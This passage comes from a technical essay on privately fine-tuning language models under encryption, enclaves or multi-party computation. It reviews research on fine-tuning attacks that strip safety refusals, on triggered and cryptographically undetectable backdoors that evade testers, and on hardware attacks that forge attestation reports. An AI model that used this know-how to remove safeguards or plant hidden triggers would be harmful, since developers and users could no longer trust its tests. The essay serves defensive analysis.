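These restrictions don't protect the safeguards. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) placed rank-8 adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained them on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests the model answered without refusing rose from 3% to 96%. Drake and Eberstadt describe earlier work that found a direction for emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned with a rank-one adapter, the lowest possible rank.

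Another option is to limit how far training can move the weights. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) studied this for federated learning with hidden updates. One of their experiments had 30 clients per round. If every honest update has a length of 1, an attacker can multiply its own update by 30 so that the full malicious change enters the model after averaging. If the server rejects updates longer than 1.5, at most a twentieth of the intended change gets through.

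The server can't measure the length of a hidden update, so each client commits to its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the length is within the limit. The server discards any update without a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues tested these limits on two image classifiers. The limits stopped every attack by a malicious client that took part in only one round. They also stopped a client that took part in every round from making the model misread common images, such as by reading ordinary 7s as 1s. But when that client targeted rare images, such as 7s written in the European style, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on one classifier and after 500 on the other. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to succeed.

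Limiting the length of each client's update works because honest clients can then outweigh a dishonest one. When a single hospital fine-tunes a model, there are no other clients' updates to dilute harmful ones. The attack on Llama-2 by Qi and colleagues needed only five training steps, so a limit that allowed hundreds of ordinary steps would probably not have stopped it.

In the data-encrypted arrangement, the server could enforce such a limit without proof, because it runs the optimizer and chooses the number and size of the steps. In the split arrangement, the hospital could prove that one adapter was within the limit and then use another.

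The server could also add its own training examples. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals with their 100 harmful ones, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-graded answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. When they mixed 250 such examples into Alpaca, the share fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code eliminated the emergent misalignment.

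A server that trains on encrypted records could add examples of refusals to the training data without reading the records, if the hospital agreed to this. But refusals can help hide a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained one model on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals of requests without it. The model's answers received the worst grade for harmfulness on 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have approved the model.

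### Projecting the adapter onto permitted directions

The developer could limit the direction of a change instead of its size. A projection keeps the part of a change that lies along permitted directions and discards the rest. If the only permitted direction is (1, 1), the change (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), because each new number is half the sum of the old ones. A server can do this to encrypted numbers, since projection only requires adding them and multiplying them by known values.

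Safe LoRA takes its permitted directions from the developer's own safety training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the model before that training from the weights afterwards, which gives a matrix V. From this it calculates

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in V. It then replaces the adapter's product AB with CAB. Strictly speaking this isn't a projection, because it doesn't discard any direction completely unless V is zero there. It weakens or strengthens each direction according to how much the safety training changed the weights along it.

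A developer's server could apply this to an encrypted adapter by replacing A with CA and leaving B unchanged. The server has C unencrypted, so it would be multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers. For a rank-8 adapter, this takes about as much computation as passing eight tokens through the layer, and the server has to do it only once, after training.

Safe LoRA also decides which layers to change, and that part is harder under encryption. It calculates how similar AB and CAB are and changes a layer only if the similarity falls below a threshold. The server could avoid the square roots and division in the similarity formula by comparing squared values, but it would still have to compare encrypted numbers. It could avoid that comparison by changing every layer or choosing the layers in advance. Hsu and colleagues found that changing more layers tends to make the model less useful.

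The method was tested without encryption on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal, which was 3.0% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Ordinary adapter | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% |

In the mixed test, changing 11% of the adapter layers was enough, and the quality of the summaries hardly fell. The result for purely harmful data is less impressive than it looks, because Safe LoRA may have just switched off most of the adapter. Hsu and colleagues changed every layer in that test, and the model then scored almost the same as the original on harmfulness and general usefulness.

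The training data in these tests was not designed to defeat Safe LoRA. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways around it. A hospital could look for harmful changes that survive the multiplication by C, and a developer that couldn't read the adapter wouldn't know whether the hospital had succeeded.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues later questioned whether safety has directions of its own. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the parts of the update that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. The models became both less harmful and worse at mathematics. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but harmed mathematical performance more. The researchers found the same lack of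 separation in five models.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found a cleaner separation when the safety training itself used an adapter, whose changes hardly overlapped with the main directions of the existing weights. This may help a developer add safeguards without making the model less useful, but it doesn't show that a projection would block later harmful changes.

*CSULoRA* (2026), a newer method, shrinks parts of a finished adapter according to how much they overlap with such directions, while changing the adapter as little as possible. It greatly reduced the success of attacks in tests, but the paper describes it as a practical correction, not a formal guarantee of safe behaviour. Nobody appears to have run Safe LoRA or a similar method on an encrypted adapter.

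### Backdoors that no test can find

A developer that can decrypt the adapter can search it for backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a search can be infeasible. In their example, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as one that decides on loans. The company returns the classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. The key lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier reverses its decision.

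The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test, including any that nobody has invented yet, can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by chance. Semantic security likewise holds against every efficient test.

Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction. The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the network. If part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the network reverses its answer. Finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ would require forging a signature. A client can therefore run as many tests as its computing power allows without finding any difference. This holds only for a client that queries the classifier without examining its weights.

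The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even when someone examines the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for random Fourier features, a simple method that applies randomly chosen cosine functions to the inputs and trains only the final layer. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

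For random Fourier features, the proof that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that a continuous version of the learning-with-errors problem is hard. An auditor who could reliably detect the backdoor could also solve lattice problems related to those that protect encrypted data.

These theorems don't directly cover an adapter in a transformer. The stronger results concern much simpler models, and a low-rank adapter may not have room for a signature check. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks, but assumes that the trainer scrambles the finished network to hide how it works. It also shows how to plant such backdoors in language models. Even so, the theorems rule out any general guarantee that a model that passes a test has no backdoor.

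Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their signature-based version can survive it. They suggest adding random noise to every input, which can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. However, the client has to know roughly how large those changes are.

A proof of correct training from an agreed random seed is more promising, because the trainer could no longer choose the random numbers. This suits a contractor that only provides computing power, but it works less well when the trainer also provides the expertise, because the client then doesn't know which procedure to ask for.

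### Backdoors that enter through the data

A contractor that must prove it ran the training correctly, using agreed random numbers, can no longer plant a backdoor through the weights or the starting values. It can still doctor the training examples, but Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through training labels can't have the same cryptographic protection.

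An attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and training teaches the model to tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to learn the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

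The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. It doesn't cover how to get them or how to notice that a backdoor exists. Such examples usually come from red-teaming or investigating an incident, and both require someone to read the model's answers. In the data-encrypted arrangement, only the hospital can do that. If someone else doctored its records, the hospital could investigate and recover the rule. If the hospital planted the backdoor itself, the developer would have no examples to learn from.

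### Whether to allow private fine-tuning

Developers could respond to these risks by allowing private fine-tuning under strict conditions or by refusing to let anyone adapt a capable model unseen.

One argument for allowing it is that customers like the hospital have good reasons to keep their data secret. Qi and colleagues note that inspecting customers' fine-tuning data raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. A hospital that can't accept such inspection may instead fine-tune an open model on its own machines, where the developer has no influence. If it uses the developer's server, the developer at least knows who the customer is, can limit the number of queries and can end the service.

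In the data-encrypted arrangement, the server can also limit what the model returns, because it chooses which encrypted values to send back. If it returns only three scores for three diagnoses, the hospital can't get instructions for a weapon in readable form, whatever the adapter has learned. The developer can enforce this limit without reading anything or knowing which weights keep the model safe. The limit doesn't prevent wrong diagnoses, but the hospital can test for those itself.

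The case against private fine-tuning is strongest for models that write free text and contain knowledge that could be used to do serious harm. Knowing who the customer is doesn't tell the developer what the model was trained to do, and even a well-meaning customer can weaken its safeguards by training on harmless data. If the queries and answers are also encrypted, the developer has no readable record for investigating misuse. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) argues that a provider that fine-tunes a model on users' data and then runs it is directly responsible for the safety of its outputs, and may face legal liability for harmful ones. On this view, a developer shouldn't accept that responsibility for a model it can't test.

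Much of the disagreement depends on how much protection readable data and models provide. Inspecting the data can miss problems, and no test can rule out every backdoor, so encryption takes away less than it may seem. But an ordinary test shows whether a model still refuses harmful requests, and in the data-encrypted and split arrangements the developer can't run such a test without the hospital's cooperation.

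For a classifier with a few possible answers, that loss is acceptable because the limit on outputs prevents the worst misuse. For a capable model that writes text, the restrictions a developer can impose without reading the adapter are too weak to replace the test. Limits on rank and layers failed against 100 harmful examples, limits on size work only if honest participants outweigh the dishonest one, and projection is untested against an attacker who plans for it. Until there is a trustworthy way to score an encrypted adapter, a developer with such a model has good reason to insist on testing the result before anyone uses it.

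## Adding protected hardware or several independent servers

Under homomorphic encryption, the developer can't test the adapter and the hospital can't check the computation. Protected hardware and multi-party computation can help. Protected hardware processes the weights and the records unencrypted inside a chip, where neither owner can see the other's data. This requires trusting the chip and whoever has physical access to it. Multi-party computation splits every number between several servers so that no single server can read it. This requires trusting the servers' operators not to combine their shares.

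### How a machine proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor region that shields code and data from the machine's owner. The processor usually encrypts the enclave's memory and stops even the operating system from reading it. Recent versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine.

Over the internet an enclave looks like any other server, so the hospital needs evidence before it sends any records. The procedure for this is called remote attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describe its main parts:

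1. The chip's maker burns a secret number into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker vouches for that key with a certificate.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the firmware to the training program.
3. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
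4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce.
5. The hospital checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements. The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old report.
6. The hospital releases its data only if everything matches.

Changing one line of the training program changes its hash, so the altered program would fail the check. But a matching hash is reassuring only if someone has read the program. *Double Blind Evals* points out that an enclave running unknown code could copy all of a user's data out of the enclave.

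Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting every party inspect the source code. The parties also need to know that the compiled program matches this code. One party can build and publish the program, and the others can repeat the build and compare the results.

Fine-tuning a language model also needs a graphics processor (GPU), and NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its connection to the CPU and provides a separate attestation. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation lets a client verify that the GPU is genuine and that the confidential mode is on.

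### Fine-tuning and testing inside an enclave

Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs describe how a developer could run a secret model on someone else's machines. The weights are encrypted in ordinary storage, and the developer's key service holds the storage key that decrypts them. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The key service checks the report, encrypts the storage key with that public key and sends it back, so only this enclave can decrypt the weights.

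That design covers inference, but the same mechanism would work for fine-tuning. The developer and the hospital would first agree on a program that includes the training settings, a behavioural test and a pass mark. Each would check the attestation report and then give the program the key to its own files. The program would decrypt the weights and the records, train the adapter and run the test. If the adapter passed, the program would sign it and encrypt it for the agreed recipient. If it failed, the program would delete it and report only the failure.

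Without the signature, the hospital could train a second adapter and use that one instead. If predictions also come from an enclave, its program can refuse any adapter without a valid signature. The test questions can stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave, so the hospital can't prepare its records for them. The hospital also can't skip the test or change its score, although the test can't rule out every backdoor.

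*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running agreed safety benchmarks inside enclaves, so that users can verify a model's compliance without seeing the model or the test data. It acknowledges that this leaves everyone dependent on the hardware's makers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND, a research organisation that strongly recommends confidential computing to protect the weights of the most dangerous models from state-sponsored thieves. RAND asks for protection against physical attacks, encryption keys that never leave the enclave, and audited code. Keys kept elsewhere are an easier target. If a developer stores them in a cloud provider's key service, a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave.

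### What confidential computing costs

Because the enclave works on unencrypted numbers, the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The extra time goes into encrypting what moves between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. The authors work at Confidential.ai. They measured these times for one training step on eight B200 processors:

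| Model and number format | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the extra time to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Training an adapter for a model that fits on one GPU would avoid that traffic, so it would probably slow down less.

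For inference, they found a loss of 1 to 3% with a well-configured system, but 30 to 40% with some standard software. Results on the older H100 processor were also mixed. Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput in *Confidential LLM Inference*, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21 to 30% longer.

These losses are tiny compared with those of homomorphic encryption. In confidential mode, eight B200 processors generated 177 tokens per second for a single request, running a model that uses about six billion of its weights per token. Belfort's Bel-0 runs an eight-billion-weight model on the same number of B200s at 1.7 tokens per second.

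### Attacks on the hardware

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, describes an awkward trust problem in current clouds, where the same company usually hosts the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. Because that company can open the machine, a customer has to trust it not to attack the chips physically, while assuming that it might attack through software.

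In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that physical attacks can be cheap by placing small circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM did this with DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail then did it with DDR5, which current servers use. With TEE.fail, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestation reports and used them to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU.

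SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded to Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fall outside what their products are meant to withstand. Intel kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing.

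De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, using a board whose parts cost $159. Encrypted server memory lacks freshness, meaning the processor can tell that a value decrypts correctly but not that it is the latest value written to that location. DDRop makes the processor accept old data as new. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

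With such a forgery, the machine's operator could start a program that copies out the weights and the records, and both owners would see an attestation report that looked correct and send their keys. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack of this kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system; earlier ones only read data.

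*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that uses only software, so it needs no physical access. The attack lets the software that manages the virtual machines read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

A client can also use attestation to correctly verify a legitimate server but end up encrypting its data for a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into this problem led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented it. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

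Software flaws can often be patched, but the physical attacks make it important who keeps the machine. The hospital could take its time attacking the chip for the weights if the machine were in its own server room, and the developer could get the records in the same way if it kept the machine. A contractor that neither side trusts is a poor choice too. The safest host is probably a company with guarded data centres and a reputation to lose. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, in addition to the chip's maker, vouch for the individual machine. This would help clients avoid a machine in a stranger's hands, but they would have to trust that organisation.

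### Splitting the secrets between servers

Secure multi-party computation needs no special chips. Each owner splits every number into random shares and gives each server one share. Suppose two servers work modulo 1,000, the developer has the weight 5 and the hospital has the value 3:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's 5 | 312 | 693 | 5 |
| Hospital's 3 | 540 | 463 | 3 |
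| Each server adds its shares | 852 | 156 | 8 |

The share 312 could belong to any number from 0 to 999, depending on the other share, so neither server learns anything from its own shares. The servers also added 5 and 3 without exchanging a message.

Multiplication does need messages. The servers can use shares of prepared random numbers, say 11 and 20, and of their product, 220. Neither server knows these numbers. The servers tell each other enough to work out that 5 is 6 less than 11 and that 3 is 17 less than 20. These differences reveal nothing because 11 and 20 are random. The product is then

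5 × 3 = (11 − 6)(20 − 17) = 220 − 6·20 − 17·11 + 6·17 = 15

Each server can calculate its share of the result by itself, because every term is either known to both servers or is a known number times a secret-shared one. This method needs no noise management or bootstrapping, but the servers have to keep exchanging messages.

Comparisons require especially heavy communication. *PriFFT* (2025), a system for fine-tuning models with 12 to 355 million weights, gives the traffic for one comparison in another protocol, ABY2, as 8l(l + log₂ l) bits, where l is the length of the numbers in bits. For 64-bit numbers, this is 35,840 bits, or about 4.5 kilobytes, per comparison.

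Computing softmax requires finding the largest score in every row. For a 128-token record, that takes 127 comparisons in each of 128 rows. The base version of BERT repeats this 144 times, because each of its 12 layers has 12 sets of attention scores. At ABY2's rate, finding these maxima for one forward pass would take about 10.5 gigabytes of traffic, or 84 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Over three epochs on 1,000 records, this step would take almost three days, not counting the exponentials, the divisions and the backward pass.

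Newer systems are designed to avoid such traffic. *PriFFT* uses a hybrid of sharing methods. *SecP-Tuning* removes the backward pass. It trains a prompt, here meaning extra rows of numbers that the model processes along with the text. The system runs the model forward with different prompts and uses the resulting losses, rather than gradients, to find better ones. This kind of search works best with few trainable values, so it would probably be hard to use for an adapter with tens of thousands.

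Mia and Amini write that combining adapters from several clients requires more computation with homomorphic encryption, but a more complicated protocol with secret shares. Two servers in the same data centre can exchange gigabytes quickly, but servers run by independent operators may be far apart, which would slow the exchange.

The secrecy depends on at least one server keeping its shares to itself. If the developer runs one server and the hospital runs the other, both have good reason to. Two contractors have less reason, and they could combine their copies years later without either owner noticing.

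The servers could also enforce a behavioural test. Nobody can read the adapter until both servers send their shares to the same recipient, so the developer's server can hold back its share until the adapter passes. But the servers must first combine their shares of the test score to reveal it, and a dishonest server can change the score by misreporting its share, just as a key-holder can in the joint-key arrangement. *PriFFT* proves its protocols secure only against semi-honest attackers, who follow the protocol and so would not misreport a share. Authentication tags like those in Muse can prevent misreporting, but they add overhead.

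### Offsite-tuning as a cheaper alternative

Offsite-tuning, a method from Xiao and colleagues, avoids all this traffic. The hospital trains a few of the model's real layers around a weakened stand-in for the rest. According to *PEMA* (2023), the developer distills the model to a third of its size, which takes a lot of computation. After that, both sides do ordinary training and inference.

*ScaleOT* (2024) lists three conditions for the method to be worthwhile. The full model with the trained layers plugged in must do better than the original model, or fine-tuning was pointless. It must also do better than the hospital's own copy, or the hospital would just keep the copy. And it should come close to a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

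Later work has concentrated on adjusting this balance. *ScaleOT* and *GradOT* (2025) both let the developer choose how much usefulness to give up for privacy. But a weak stand-in mainly shows that the hospital would gain little by keeping it, not how much someone could work out about the missing weights. Even the performance gap can almost disappear, as it did on the SciQ science test.

The method makes testing easy, though, because the developer gets the trained layers unencrypted and can run any test before offering the model to anyone. That access reduces the hospital's privacy somewhat, and the developer still can't control what the hospital does with its own copy.

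| Method | Main cost | Whom the owners must trust | Who can enforce a behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, data-encrypted | Very slow arithmetic | The server, to run the agreed computation | Nobody without the hospital's cooperation, unless the server can apply an encrypted pass mark |
| Protected hardware | About 10 to 25% more time for training on eight GPUs | The chip makers, the machine's host and the people who check the program | The program in the enclave |
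| Multi-party computation | Heavy traffic between servers | At least one server's operator, not to share what it holds | Either server, if tags protect the score |
| Offsite-tuning | Making the stand-in, and some loss of quality | Each other, because both reveal part of their secrets | The developer, but only for the full model |

Protected hardware is the best of these options on cost and testing for a large text-generating model. But one forged attestation report can expose both the weights and the records. Homomorphic encryption avoids this because the server never holds a key that could decrypt the records.

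### Homomorphic encryption with an enclave as key-holder

Protected hardware and homomorphic encryption could also divide the work. A small enclave would generate the homomorphic keys and attest to the public key. The hospital would encrypt its records under that key, and if a contractor did the computing, the developer would encrypt the base weights too. An ordinary server would train the adapter on ciphertexts and run the test questions through the model. The enclave would first decrypt only the answers and grade them. If the adapter failed, the enclave would decrypt nothing further.

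This solves the problem of grading answers that nobody can read. The enclave could also replace bootstrapping by decrypting an exhausted ciphertext and encrypting it again. That would save a lot of time, but the enclave would handle readable activations, and the server would have to wait for it each time.

The server could still cheat by sending the enclave a patient record in place of a test answer. Because the enclave has the key, it could check for this by decrypting the inputs and outputs of a few randomly chosen steps and redoing those steps with ordinary arithmetic. It might still miss a single false step.

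Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls cryptography combined with secure hardware "our most powerful tool for protecting our digital lives". Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products. The design here is only a sketch, put together from existing parts. Two published systems come close to its hardware half, but neither uses homomorphic encryption:

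- In the system of Jin and colleagues, the provider fine-tunes on ordinary processors and commits to hashes of the intermediate states. Afterwards, an enclave repeats the parts that the client selects and returns only the verdict, so the weights stay hidden from the client.
- In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, an enclave keeps the model, the optimizer and the random noise. An untrusted GPU calculates the gradients, and the enclave recomputes a random sample of them.

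In both systems, the ordinary processors work on unencrypted numbers, so whoever runs them can read the data. Homomorphic encryption would prevent this, but it would make training as slow as any other encrypted training.

Who hosts the enclave also matters, because anyone who breaks into it gets the decryption key and can decrypt every ciphertext they have kept. If one contractor hosts both the enclave and the main server, a successful attack on the enclave lets it decrypt everything on the server, and the encryption then gives the owners very little protection. The owners could use two unrelated companies, but would then have to trust them not to collude.

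Another option is to split the key among the developer, the hospital and the enclave, as in the joint-key arrangement. An attacker who broke the enclave would then get only one share, but could still approve a bad adapter or pass off a piece of the secret model as a test answer. The developer and the hospital would also have to take part in every decryption, so the enclave could no longer refresh ciphertexts by itself, and the server would have to go back to bootstrapping.
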